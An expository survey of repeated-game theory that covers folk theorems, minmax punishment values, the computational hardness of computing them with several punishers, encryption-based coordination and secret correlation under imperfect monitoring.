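The punishment depends on Player 1 not seeing the coin. Fudenberg and Maskin let their players use a public randomising device, which everyone observes. This does not change the Nash bound, because Player 1 can respond to the public result. They note that with three or more players, a device hidden from the punished player could lower that player's payoff further, and they exclude such devices.

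*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* constructs an equilibrium in which the players repeat a fixed sequence of actions until someone deviates. The other players then use their next moves to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. From that number, each of them computes the same stream of seemingly random choices, which they use to punish the deviator forever.

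The deviator sees every move in this exchange and, with unlimited computing power, could work out the secret and predict everything that follows. The construction therefore assumes that all players can do only computations of reasonable length, and that this is not enough to break the encryption. The earlier argument that repetition cannot lower the value relied on Player 1 being able to calculate the punishers' probabilities from the history. A player who cannot do this may have to accept the correlated minmax value.

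The lowest equilibrium payoff also depends on what players observe. Gossner and Hörner (2010), in *When is the lowest equilibrium payoff in a repeated game equal to…*, study repeated games in which players get imperfect signals about past actions. They identify the signal structures under which a player's lowest equilibrium payoff equals the stage game's minmax value for every payoff table. If the signals nearly meet this condition, then under a further assumption the two values are also close, however patient the players are. With other signals, an equilibrium may give a player less than the stage game's minmax value, but it cannot give less than the minmax value of the infinite game itself, because the three-line proof applies to that game directly.

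### The Nash folk theorem

So far we have used the bound only to exclude payoffs. In a repeated game with long-run average payoffs, every remaining payoff is the payoff of some equilibrium. This result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

A payoff vector is *feasible* if it is a weighted average of the payoff vectors in the stage game's table. Players can reach such an average by switching between outcomes. For example, if they alternate between outcomes worth (2, −1) and (1, 1), they average (1.5, 0). By the theorem, the Nash equilibrium payoffs of a repeated game under the long-run average are exactly the feasible payoff vectors that are individually rational, meaning that they give each player at least their minmax value.

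We have already proved that no equilibrium gives a player less than the bound. For the converse, Sorin takes any feasible and individually rational vector d and builds an equilibrium as follows.

1. Choose a definite sequence of joint actions whose long-run average is d. If the weights are fractions, a repeating cycle will do. If not, use a series of cycles that approximate the weights ever more closely.
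2. Everyone follows the sequence as long as everyone has followed it so far.
3. If player i is the first to depart from it, the others switch to the punishment strategy against player i and never switch back.

If nobody departs, the players' long-run average payoffs are d. If player i departs, they may gain at that stage, but a single stage has no effect on a long-run average. From then on, player i's expected payoff at each stage is at most vᵢ, so by the law of large numbers their long-run average is at most vᵢ too. Since dᵢ is at least vᵢ, player i does not gain by departing.

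For an example, take the prisoner's dilemma again with more convenient numbers:

| | Player 2 denies | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 denies** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minmax value is 0. If the opponent confesses, the player's best reply is to confess too, which gives 0. The player does better if the opponent sometimes denies.

The feasible payoffs fill the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). Requiring both payoffs to be at least 0 leaves a smaller quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5). Its area is half that of the larger one, so half of the feasible payoffs are also equilibrium payoffs.

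Many of these equilibria are odd. Sorin points out that players could agree to cooperate only at prime-numbered stages. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both would then deny at stages 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and confess otherwise. Their average payoff would be 0.168 over the first thousand stages, about 0.078 over the first million, and 0 in the long run, because primes become rarer. This is a Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer to deny at every stage. The folk theorem identifies the agreements that could last, but it gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

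The set of equilibrium payoffs is much smaller if groups of players can break an agreement together. Aumann proved in 1959 that the equilibria surviving every such joint deviation correspond to the *core* of the stage game, the outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players together can improve on any payoff inside the smaller quadrilateral, so only its upper-right edge remains, from (1.5, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 1.5).

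With three players, the bound can depend on whether the punishers can coordinate. In the matching game, Players 2 and 3 want as many three-way matches as possible. If all three players match at a share q of the stages, Player 1 averages 1 − q and the other two average q. Player 1's bound is 3/4, so q can be at most 1/4, and the players can agree to match at every fourth stage but no more often. If Players 2 and 3 share a coin flip at every stage that Player 1 can't see, they can threaten to hold Player 1 to 1/2 instead, and the players can agree to match at every other stage. Sorin shows that whenever players can use such devices, the folk theorem holds with the correlated minmax value as the bound.

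### How patient the players must be

If the players discount the future, the gain from a breach counts for something. Suppose an agreement pays a player c at every stage, and the best one-stage breach pays B. After a breach, the player gets at most v a stage, where v is the player's minmax value. The breach does not pay if

λB + (1−λ)v ≤ c, which means λ ≤ (c − v)/(B − v).

The numerator is what the player stands to lose at every later stage, and the denominator is how much better the breach itself is than being punished. For the games discussed so far, the formula gives:

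| Agreement | c | B | v | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both deny (payoffs 9, 10, 0, 5) | 9 | 10 | 5 | 4/5 |
| Both deny (payoffs 1, 2, −1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rowena divides evenly | 10 | 100 | 0 | 1/10 |

Rowena has to be the most patient because greed gives her ten times as much as the agreement. According to Aumann, if a dollar next year is worth less than 90 cents today, Rowena will be greedy whatever Colin threatens.

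In the version of the prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 1/2, players less patient than this threshold requires cannot cooperate even occasionally. Fudenberg and Maskin note that if λ is above 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both players to confess at every stage, and that many other equilibria appear as soon as λ falls to 1/2.

We can prove this for agreements that follow a definite path by using the on-path bound. In this game, a player who denies gives up exactly 1 point, whatever the other player does. If a player denies at some stage, their payoff w from the next stage onwards must therefore satisfy (1−λ)w ≥ λ, so w is greater than 1 when λ is above 1/2. If both players denied at the same stage, both would need more than 1 afterwards, but the two payoffs never add up to more than 2. So at most one player can deny at any stage, which means that the payoffs at each stage add up to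 at most 1. But if one player denied, that player would need more than 1 afterwards, and the other would need at least 0 by the on-path bound. These payoffs would add up to more than 1, so neither player can ever deny.

For the general case, Fudenberg and Maskin state that any feasible payoff vector that gives every player strictly more than their minmax value is a Nash equilibrium payoff if the players discount the future little enough. They use a public randomising device so that the players can achieve this vector exactly. Without one, the players must alternate between joint actions, playing each a whole number of times, so the theorem gives payoffs within ε of the target.

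### Payoffs exactly at the bound

The long-run average version of the theorem includes payoffs exactly at the bound, while the discounted version requires payoffs strictly above it. For example, suppose that the two prisoners alternate between (2, −1) and (1, 1). Player 2 always denies and Player 1 confesses at every other stage, so Player 1 averages 1.5 and Player 2 averages 0, which is exactly Player 2's bound. Under the long-run average this is an equilibrium, because a breach would also leave Player 2 with an average of at most 0.

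Under discounting, the agreement is not an equilibrium for any λ. Whenever the next stage would give Player 2 −1, the rest of the agreement is worth −λ/(2−λ) to Player 2 (about −0.05 if λ is 0.1), but Player 2 can get 0 by confessing from then on. The loss from staying in the agreement is smaller for a more patient player, but it is never zero.

The players can make the agreement hold by moving slightly away from the bound. If they deny together twice for every stage at which Player 1 alone confesses, they average 4/3 and 1/3. Player 2 is most tempted to confess at the second joint denial, just before losing a point. Calculating the discounted sums shows that the agreement holds if λ is at most about 0.17. Longer cycles with a smaller share of extra denials come closer to (1.5, 0), but they require more patience.

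Such a repair is impossible in some games. Sorin gives an example due to Forges, Mertens and Neyman in which Players 1 and 2 each choose 1 or 2. Player 1 gets 1 if their choices match, and Player 2 gets 1 if they do not. Player 3 has no choices and gets 1 if both choose 2. The minmax value is 1/2 for Players 1 and 2, and 0 for Player 3.

If Player 2 always chooses 2 and Player 1 alternates between 2 and 1, all three players average 1/2, so (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium payoff by the folk theorem for the long-run average. With discounting, the only equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 1/2, 1/4), however patient the players are.

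The on-path bound explains this too. After every history that play can reach, Players 1 and 2 must each expect at least 1/2, and their payoffs always sum to 1, so each must expect exactly 1/2 from then on, whatever has just happened. With no future reward or punishment, they have to play an equilibrium of the one-shot game at every stage, and its only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. Both then choose 2 a quarter of the time, so Player 3's payoff is 1/4.

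Such games are exceptional. Sorin states that, as λ goes to zero, the discounted equilibrium payoffs fill the whole set of feasible and individually rational payoffs if the game has only two players, or if some feasible vector gives every player strictly more than the minmax value. The example meets neither condition, because it has three players and no feasible vector gives both Player 1 and Player 2 more than 1/2.

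The result for the long-run average may depend on ignoring too much. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, objects that the average disregards anything that happens in a finite period, and he studies players who care about gains in such a period but do not discount. Under his *overtaking criterion*, a player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if the first stream's running total eventually gets ahead and stays ahead by at least some fixed amount.

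Suppose an agreement gives a player 1 at every stage, equal to the player's minmax value, and a breach gives 3 once. The player gains nothing from the breach under the long-run average, but does gain under the overtaking criterion, because the player's total can stay 2 points ahead forever. Rubinstein proves that repeating an outcome at every stage is an equilibrium under this criterion if and only if every player either has no profitable one-stage breach or gets strictly more than the minmax value. The bound therefore works much as it does under discounting with very patient players.

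The folk theorems of the 1970s were mostly about whether the threats themselves could be rational. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibrium in 1976, and Ariel Rubinstein independently proved one at about the same time. Neither proof appeared in print until Aumann and Shapley (1994) presented theirs in *Long-term competition*, as part of a study of long-running rivalry between nations.

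### Seeing a breach and tracing it to one player

The construction behind the folk theorem works only if the other players notice a breach and know who committed it. Sorin stresses that the agreement must name a definite sequence of actions rather than a probability distribution over sequences. Any departure from a definite sequence is visible at once.

An agreement could instead require Player 1 to toss a fair coin at every stage to choose between denying and confessing. Player 1 would like to confess every time, so Player 2 might decide to punish after ten confessions in a row, which a fair coin produces in any given ten stages with a probability of only 1/1024. But the game never ends, so even an honest Player 1 will almost certainly have such a run eventually, and Player 2 will then punish someone who kept the agreement. A simpler agreement has Player 1 confess at odd stages and deny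 at even ones, which gives the same long-run average and needs no statistical test.

In a stochastic game, the players may have no such substitute, because what they can achieve may depend on randomising in a way that varies from stage to stage. They then need a statistical test that rarely flags a player who has complied but still detects every profitable deviation. Flesch and Solan use a test of this kind, from a 2022 paper by Alon and colleagues, to prove that an ε-equilibrium exists after at least one history of every stochastic game they consider.

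The punishers often randomise as well, and nobody can tell from a single action whether they are using the right probabilities. This does not matter for a Nash equilibrium, because the punishment never begins and so no player can gain by planning to carry it out badly.

It doesn't matter what happens if two players breach the agreement at the same stage, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand a change of strategy by one player. Fudenberg and Maskin have the other players ignore such a double breach, while Sorin has them punish whichever of the two comes first in some fixed order.

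In the prisoner's dilemma, the players do not need to know who broke the agreement, since both confessing forever holds both of them to 0. With three players, the punishers may need to know, because there may be no single punishment that holds every player to their minmax value. Suppose that three players each choose 1 or 2, and all of them get 1 if the choices are the same and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different numbers. But two of the three always choose the same number, and the third can get 1 by choosing it too. Fudenberg and Maskin show that mixed actions do not solve the problem, because some player can always get at least 1/4.

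Sometimes players see only the consequences of an action. Sorin describes a result by Roy Radner about an employer who observes how well a job turns out but not how hard the employee worked. Radner assumes that any slacking that benefits the employee also changes the probabilities of the possible results, so over a long time the employer can detect it by comparing the results with what honest work would produce. When payoffs are long-run averages, any feasible pair of payoffs that is better for both than some one-shot equilibrium is an equilibrium payoff.

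Cooperation is harder to sustain when two partners both work unobserved and each sees only whether their joint project went well. After a bad result, neither can tell whether the other was lazy or unlucky. If the result had no effect on how they treated each other later, both would behave as in a one-shot game. To give each other a reason to work, they have to make the future worse for both after a bad result, even though bad results also occur when both have worked hard. Sorin cites an example by Radner, Myerson and Maskin in which the loss from these punishments keeps the payoffs of every discounted equilibrium a fixed distance below the best feasible payoffs, no matter how patient the partners are.

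## Computing the value of one stage against several punishers

In a repeated game where everyone sees all past actions, a player's minmax value is the minmax value of the stage game, so we can compute it from a single table of payoffs. The computation is easy, even for large tables, if there is only one punisher or if several punishers share a coin flip hidden from the punished player. If two punishers randomise independently, it is hard in general, and the exact value may be irrational.

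### The linear program

A *linear program* minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. To find player i's correlated minmax value, let x(a₋ᵢ) be the probability that the punishers play the combination of actions a₋ᵢ, and let t be a ceiling on what player i can earn. The program is to minimise t subject to

Σ x(a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ t for every action aᵢ of player i,

Σ x(a₋ᵢ) = 1, and x(a₋ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every a₋ᵢ,

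where both sums run over all combinations in A₋ᵢ. The first line contains one constraint for each action of player i, and together these constraints ensure that no action earns more than t. If there is only one punisher, the combinations are just that punisher's actions, and the program gives the ordinary minmax value.

In the matching game, where Player 1 gets 0 if all three choices match and 1 otherwise, the two constraints on t are 1 − x(1,1) ≤ t and 1 − x(2,2) ≤ t. Adding them gives 2t ≥ 2 − x(1,1) − x(2,2) ≥ 1, so t is at least 1/2. The punishers reach 1/2 by playing (1,1) and (2,2) with probability 1/2 each.

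Computers solve linear programs in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, note that this makes two-player repeated games easy. Michael Littman and Peter Stone showed in 2005 how to compute the punishments, and from them a Nash equilibrium, in polynomial time.

### Products of probabilities

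If Players 2 and 3 randomise independently, x(a₂, a₃) must equal y(a₂) × z(a₃), where y and z are their mixed actions. The constraints then contain products of unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

If we fix z, the constraints are linear in y again, and vice versa. We can therefore improve y and z in turn until neither improves, but this procedure can stop before it reaches the minmax value. Suppose that both punishers in the matching game start by always choosing 1. Player 1 then chooses 2 and gets 1. As long as Player 3 always chooses 1, Player 1 gets 1 by choosing 2 whatever Player 2 does, so Player 2 cannot lower the payoff alone. The same is true of Player 3. The procedure stops at a payoff of 1, although the punishers could hold Player 1 to 3/4 by both changing at once.

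The products can also make the value irrational. Hansen and colleagues, in their 2008 paper on minmax values, give an example in which Player 1 has three actions and each punisher has two. Player 1's payoffs are:

| Actions of Players 2 and 3 | Player 1 plays 1 | Player 1 plays 2 | Player 1 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **1 and 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **2 and 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
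| **2 and 2** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities with which Players 2 and 3 play their first actions. Player 1's three actions earn pq, 1−p and 1−q, and the punishers want to make the largest of these as small as possible. Call that largest number t. Then p and q are both at least 1−t, so pq is at least (1−t)². Since pq is at most t, we need

(1−t)² ≤ t, or t² − 3t + 1 ≤ 0.

The smallest t that satisfies this is (3−√5)/2, about 0.382. The punishers achieve it by setting p = q = (√5−1)/2, about 0.618, which makes all three of Player 1's actions equally good.

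The same game is simpler when the punishers share a coin. They play each of the first three rows of the table with probability 1/3, and each of Player 1's actions then earns 1/3. Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by playing each action with probability 1/3, so this is the correlated minmax value. If a linear program with rational data has an optimum, it has a rational one. The independent value is irrational, so no linear program built from these payoffs by ordinary arithmetic can return it.

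Hansen and colleagues also show that if Player 1 has two actions, there are two punishers, and every payoff is 0 or 1, the value is always 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. In the matching game, for example, it is 3/4. A computer can find the value in time proportional to the size of the table. With a third possible payoff, the value can be irrational. Suppose that in the matching game Player 1 gets 2 for avoiding a match, 1 for a match on 1 and 0 for a match on 2. The punishers should each choose 1 with probability 2 − √2, and the value is 4√2 − 4, or about 1.66.

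Suppose the punishers form a team whose only aim is to minimize Player 1's payoff. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller showed that, for any optimal punishment, Player 1 has a mixed action that, together with the punishment, forms a Nash equilibrium of this one-shot game. They called this a *team-maxmin equilibrium*. In the three-action game's equilibrium, Player 1 plays the first action with probability 1/√5, about 0.447, and each of the others with probability about 0.276. Each punisher's two actions are then equally good, and Player 1's expected payoff is 0.382.

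Player 1 plays this mixed action in equilibrium, but it does not give the highest guaranteed payoff. It earns Player 1 only 0.276 if Player 2 always plays 1 and Player 3 always plays 2, whereas playing each action a third of the time guarantees 0.333.

### How colouring a graph becomes a punishment

Borgs and colleagues proved that, in three-player games where each player has n actions and all payoffs are 0 or 1, it is *NP-hard* to approximate a player's minmax value to within 3/n². This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for the approximation would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists generally believe that no such algorithm exists.

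Their proof turns a graph-colouring problem into a game. The problem is to decide whether one can colour the vertices of a graph red, green or blue so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. In the game, each of the two punishers names a vertex and a colour for it. Player 1 picks one punisher and guesses which vertex that punisher named. Player 1 gets 1 if the guess is right, if the punishers give one vertex two colours, or if they give the same colour to both ends of an edge. Otherwise Player 1 gets 0.

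Suppose the graph has m vertices and a valid colouring. The punishers agree on one such colouring in advance, and each names a random vertex with its agreed colour. Their answers never conflict, so Player 1 earns only 1/m from guessing. The punishers can do no better, because each must name some vertex with probability at least 1/m.

Now suppose that there is no valid colouring and m is at least 4. If a punisher names some vertex with probability at least 1/m + 1/(3m²), Player 1 guesses that vertex. Otherwise, both punishers spread their choices almost evenly, naming every vertex with probability at least 2/(3m). Two sets of answers without a clash would give a valid colouring, so the punishers' answers must clash on at least one pair of vertices, on average. Their answers therefore clash with probability at least (2/(3m))² = 4/(9m²). Player 1 can also guess a vertex at random, and combining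 the two chances again gives Player 1 at least 1/m + 1/(3m²).

For example, four vertices joined in a ring have a valid three-colouring, so Player 1's value is 0.25. If all four are joined to each other, three colours are not enough, and the value is at least 13/48, or about 0.271. Computing the value accurately enough would therefore be enough to determine whether a valid colouring exists. Each punisher has n = 3m actions, so the gap of 1/(3m²) equals 3/n², the precision in the theorem.

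The argument requires the punishers to randomise independently. With a shared coin, both could name the same random vertex and always call it red. Their answers would then be consistent for every graph, and the value would always be 1/m. Independent punishers need a complete colouring because neither knows which vertex the other will name.

Hansen and colleagues strengthened the theorem by giving every action many identical copies. This leaves the value unchanged but increases n, so the same gap is larger as a function of n. With enough copies, even approximating the value to within 1/nᵋ is NP-hard, for any fixed ε above zero. The permitted error still shrinks as the game grows, but it may shrink extremely slowly.

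Some special classes of games are easier. Borgs and colleagues consider *anonymous games*, in which a player's payoff depends on how many of the others choose each action, but not on who they are. If the number of actions is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minmax value to any fixed accuracy. Symmetry alone does not make the problem easier if the number of actions can grow. In *congestion games*, players share resources such as roads and slow each other down. Computing the value in these games is NP-hard even when the delay on each road grows linearly with traffic.

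### Approximating to a fixed accuracy

These hardness results do not rule out a fast algorithm that approximates the value to within a fixed error such as 0.01. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hansen and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the value to within any fixed error in *quasi-polynomial* time. This is roughly n to the power log n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

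The algorithm relies on a result of Richard Lipton and Neal Young about two-player games. Suppose a punisher has a good mixed action that spreads its probability over many actions. The punisher can replace it by drawing s actions from it at random and playing each of the s draws with equal probability. For any one action of Player 1, the chance that this replacement raises Player 1's payoff by more than ε is at most e^(−2sε²). If s is about (ln n)/(2ε²), this chance is about 1/n, which is small enough for some sample to work against all n of Player 1's actions.

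The algorithm handles the punishers one at a time:

1. Fix Player 3's part of an optimal punishment. Players 1 and 2 are now in a two-player game, so Player 2 can switch to one of these simple mixtures at a cost of at most ε.
2. Fix Player 2's simple mixture and replace Player 3's mixed action in the same way, at a further cost of at most ε.
3. Some pair of simple mixtures therefore holds Player 1 to within 2ε of the minmax value. The algorithm tries all pairs and keeps the best.

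The search is infeasible in practice. With 100 actions each and a total error of 0.1, each punisher needs a sample of 922 draws, and there are more than 10¹³⁰ possible samples. Samples of a fixed size c would make the search polynomial, but Hansen and colleagues construct games where such samples fail completely. In these games, Player 1 is certain to win if each punisher uses at most c actions, but almost never wins if the punishers spread their choices over many actions.

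They left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve a fixed error. If approximating the value this closely were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which few people expect, so a negative answer needs other evidence. Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin (2012), in *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant*, found such evidence in the *planted clique* problem. The input is a random graph on n vertices in which each pair is joined with probability p. In some cases, k vertices chosen at random have also all been joined to each other to form a clique, and the problem is to tell whether this has been done.

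A random graph already contains cliques, and if n is a million and p is 1/2, the largest has about 33 vertices. A planted clique only slightly larger is very hard to find. The best polynomial-time algorithms that the three cite need a planted clique of about √n vertices, which is 1,000 here.

The reduction turns the graph into a game in which each of the two punishers chooses a vertex. One of Player 1's actions wins if the two vertices are not joined by an edge, and the others do well if a punisher concentrates on too few vertices. If the graph has a planted clique, the punishers can spread their choices over it and keep Player 1's payoff close to 0. If it has none, Player 1's value is at least about 0.382, as in the three-action game. An algorithm that approximates the value with an error below about 0.19, half of this number, could therefore tell the two cases apart.

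Therefore, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can get its error below 0.19 by a fixed margin, unless one can detect planted cliques of size c ln n for some p and some c above −2/ln p. Such cliques are somewhat larger than those a random graph contains anyway. This is weaker evidence than NP-hardness because it rests on an assumption about random graphs. It also does not cover errors between 0.19 and 0.5, where 0.5 is the error trivially achieved by always answering 1/2.

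### When the punished player has few actions

The picture is better if the punished player has only a few actions, even if the punishers have many. Lloyd Shapley and Roger Snow proved in 1950 that, in a two-player zero-sum game, a punisher facing an opponent with k actions never needs to mix more than k actions. Hansen and colleagues apply this to each punisher in turn, holding the other fixed. Some optimal punishment therefore uses at most k actions per punisher, and we can search for it by *support enumeration*:

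1. List every way to choose k actions for Player 2 and k for Player 3.
2. For each choice, ask whether the punishers can hold Player 1 to at most α using only those actions. This is a question about whether some polynomial inequalities have a common solution in the real numbers, and a general procedure due to James Renegar answers it.
3. If the answer is yes for any choice, the minmax value is at most α. Lower α and repeat; otherwise raise it.

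Each round halves the interval, so twenty rounds locate the value to within about a millionth of the initial range. If the punishers have 100 actions each, step 1 lists about 24 million choices when k is 2 and about 26 billion when k is 3. The algorithm takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but the power of n in the running time grows with k.

Hansen and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm can improve the running time to some function of k times a fixed power of n. They use another graph problem, that of finding a clique of k vertices, all joined to each other. Their game resembles the colouring game. The punishers claim to have numbered the members of a clique from 1 to k, and each names a number and the vertex it stands for. Player 1 picks a punisher and guesses that punisher's number, and wins if the guess is right or if the two answers are inconsistent. If the clique exists, the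 punishers can hold Player 1 to 1/k.

Player 1 guesses a number rather than a vertex, and so needs only 2k actions, however large the graph is. An algorithm of the desired kind, with an error of at most 1/(4k²), would therefore find cliques just as efficiently. The clique problem is complete for a class called W[1], and computer scientists believe that some problems in this class have no such algorithm. Approximating the minmax value is thus *W[1]-hard* when the parameter is the number of actions the punished player has.

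For payoffs of 0 and 1, Hansen and colleagues called support enumeration "essentially optimal". They argued that a substantially smaller power of n would lead to an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n variables, that runs in subexponential time, meaning 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. They assumed that no such algorithm exists. Preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude have since reported such algorithms, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. The reported results contradict that assumption, but a faster algorithm for minmax values may still not exist, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT need not give one for cliques. The W[1]-hardness and NP-hardness proofs do not use the assumption.

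### Punishers who coordinate by encryption

Borgs and colleagues show that, in general, we cannot avoid this difficulty by looking for an equilibrium that needs no minmax values. They take any one-shot game and add a player called the kibitzer, who picks one of the original players and suggests a different action. If the suggestion would have earned that player more, the player transfers the difference in payoff to the kibitzer; if less, the kibitzer transfers it to the player.

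All the minmax values in this game are 0, and the only feasible payoff vector that gives everyone at least 0 gives everyone exactly 0. The values are trivial here, but the punishment is difficult to find. To hold the kibitzer to 0, the others must play a Nash equilibrium of the original game, since otherwise the kibitzer could point out a profitable change. Any method of finding equilibria for three-player repeated games would therefore also find equilibria for two-player one-shot games, a problem that is complete for the class PPAD and that computer scientists believe is intractable too.

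Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman accept this proof in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* but dispute its relevance to players with limited computing power. The proof covers all deviations, including ones that no realistic player could compute. If deviators must also run in polynomial time, the punishers can find the correlated punishment with a linear program and coordinate on it using the encrypted messages described earlier.

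Suppose Player 1 has broken an agreement in the matching game. Players 2 and 3 have no private channel, so they communicate through their moves. Choice 1 stands for the digit 0 and choice 2 for the digit 1.

1. Player 3 generates a pair of keys. Anyone who has the public key can encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. Player 3 keeps the private key and spells out the public one, move by move.
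2. Player 2 picks a random number, called the seed, encrypts it with Player 3's public key and spells out the result in the same way. Player 3 decrypts it.
3. At each later stage, both feed the seed and the stage number into a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs no polynomial-time test can distinguish from random ones. They both choose 1 or both choose 2, depending on the output.

Without the seed, Player 1 cannot tell the punishers' next choice from a fair coin toss, and so earns almost exactly 1/2 a stage.

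The proof that Player 1 gains almost nothing from watching the exchange compares the real punishment with two imaginary ones. In the first, the punishers receive truly random joint instructions from outside, so Player 1 cannot beat the correlated minmax value. In the second, they receive only a secret seed from outside and use the pseudorandom function. If Player 1 did noticeably better in the second than in the first, one could test whether a function was truly random by letting it control the punishers and watching Player 1's average payoff. If Player 1 did better still against the real exchange, a similar experiment would break the encryption.

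The punishers need time to establish this secret, and Player 1 may earn as much as 1 a stage while they exchange keys. If the exchange takes 1,000 stages and λ is 1/100,000, those stages carry just under 1% of the weight in the discounted payoff from the breach onwards, so Player 1 gets at most about 0.505 overall. If the players are impatient, the punishment may not deter a breach, because the deviator could gain too much before it starts.

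With this punishment available, an algorithm can compute an approximate equilibrium by using linear programming in two steps. It first finds a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, which gives every player at least the correlated minmax value, and converts it into a fixed sequence of joint actions with nearly the same average payoffs. It then finds a correlated punishment for each player.

The resulting theorem covers games with a fixed number of players and integer payoffs in a fixed range. Here n is the largest number of actions that any player has. For any polynomial q and large enough n, the algorithm finds strategies from which no polynomial-time deviation gains more than 1/q(n). The theorem assumes that secure public-key encryption exists and that λ is below a bound that shrinks polynomially in n. But λ must not shrink faster than every inverse polynomial in n, because the players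 would then care about stages so distant that someone could break the encryption before reaching them.

This approach replaces the independent minmax value, which it does not compute, with a lower value that is easy to compute. If the punished player can break the encryption, Players 2 and 3 can again hold that player's payoff no lower than 3/4.

### Signals the punished player cannot see

Punishers need no encryption if they can see something that the punished player cannot. In the extreme case, Players 2 and 3 see each other's choices in the matching game, but Player 1 sees nothing, not even the payoffs. Player 2 then tosses a coin to choose at the first stage, and both punishers repeat that choice forever. Player 1 cannot learn that choice, and so expects 1/2 at every later stage.

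The punished player usually sees something, so the punishers reveal a secret by using it. Suppose that Player 1 sees Player 2's choices but never Player 3's, and still does not see the payoffs. The punishers see everything. They can toss separate coins at odd stages and both copy Player 3's last choice at even stages. Player 2's copy reveals that choice to Player 1, so each secret works only once. Player 1's expected payoff is 3/4 at odd stages and 1/2 at even stages, which averages 5/8.

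To see whether the punishers can do better, we need to measure how much randomness they can keep secret from player 1. The *entropy* of a random choice is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed per choice to record a long series of such choices efficiently. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice with probabilities 0.89 and 0.11 has about half a bit. Each odd stage above creates two bits, one from each coin. Player 1 sees one of them, and the punishers use up the other at the next stage.

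The punishers can also create and use secrets at the same time. Suppose they start with a long list of shared secret coin tosses, one for each stage of a long block. At each stage, each punisher independently follows the shared toss with probability 0.89 and does the opposite with probability 0.11. The bits then balance at each stage:

- The punishers begin with 1 bit, the shared toss.
- Their independent departures from it add about half a bit each, which both punishers see.
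- Player 1 sees Player 2's choice, which looks like a fair coin toss and so reveals 1 bit.

This leaves 1 bit per stage that the punishers know and Player 1 does not. Using a rule agreed on in advance, they can extract a new list of nearly fair secret tosses for the next block from the current block's full record. The punishers both choose 1 with probability (0.89² + 0.11²)/2, or about 0.402, and both choose 2 with the same probability. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore about 0.598 per stage, compared with 0.625 when the punishers alternate between generating secret tosses and using them.

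Olivier Gossner and Tristan Tomala generalised this kind of accounting in *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2007), which characterises the best payoff that a team can guarantee in the long run for a class of games with signals. The team has to balance doing well at the current stage against producing signals that will help it coordinate later. The best guaranteed payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from two ways of playing, one that gains secret information and one that uses it.

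The two ways of playing may coincide, as in the scheme worth 0.598. In *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring: The Need for Nonstationary Strategies* (2007), Yair Goldberg noted that they coincided in every previously analysed example, and found a game where the punishers need two different ones. Finding the best balance is an optimisation problem with entropy in its constraints. In *Informationally optimal correlation* (2009), Gossner, Laraki and Tomala solved it completely for two punishers with two actions each, and used the solution to compute the minmax values of some repeated games with signals.

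If the punishers also see each other's moves imperfectly, they face the problem of sending confidential messages over a noisy line. Le Treust, Zaidi and Lasaulce (2012), in *An Achievable Rate Region for the Broadcast Wiretap Channel with Asymmetric Side Information*, apply this connection to a game with three punishers. In each block of stages, one punisher uses its moves to tell the other two, in code, what to play in the next block. The code must correct the errors in their signals while leaving the punished player's signals uninformative. The plan for the next block can therefore contain no more information than the code can deliver to the other two without leaking it to the punished player. Any plan that meets this condition gives an upper bound on the punished player's long-run minmax value, though better codes might lower this bound.

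## Discounted games: computing the value state by state

In a repeated game, the punishers can plan the worst punishment one stage at a time. If the state can change, they must also consider how their actions affect the punished player's future payoffs. Suppose a single punisher has two options. The first gives Player 1 nothing now but moves play to a state where Player 1 gets 1 forever. The second gives Player 1 a payoff of 0.4 and leaves the state as it is. The first option is harsher for a single stage, but its discounted value to Player 1 is 1−λ, while choosing the second at every stage is worth 0.4. The first option is the better punishment only if λ is above 0.6.

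### The equation

Let rᵢ(s, x) be player i's expected payoff at the current stage when the state is s and the players use the mixed actions x, and let p(s′ | s, x) be the probability that the next state is s′. The minmax values satisfy

vᵢ(s) = min over x₋ᵢ of max over xᵢ of [ λ rᵢ(s, x) + (1−λ) Σ p(s′ | s, x) vᵢ(s′) ]

for every state s, where the sum runs over all states s′ and the punishers randomise independently. Neyman (2003), in *Stochastic Games: Existence of the Minmax*, uses this equation for games with any finite number of players. The expression in brackets is player i's payoff in a one-shot game. The current stage has weight λ, and the value at the next state, with weight 1−λ, summarises everything that happens later.

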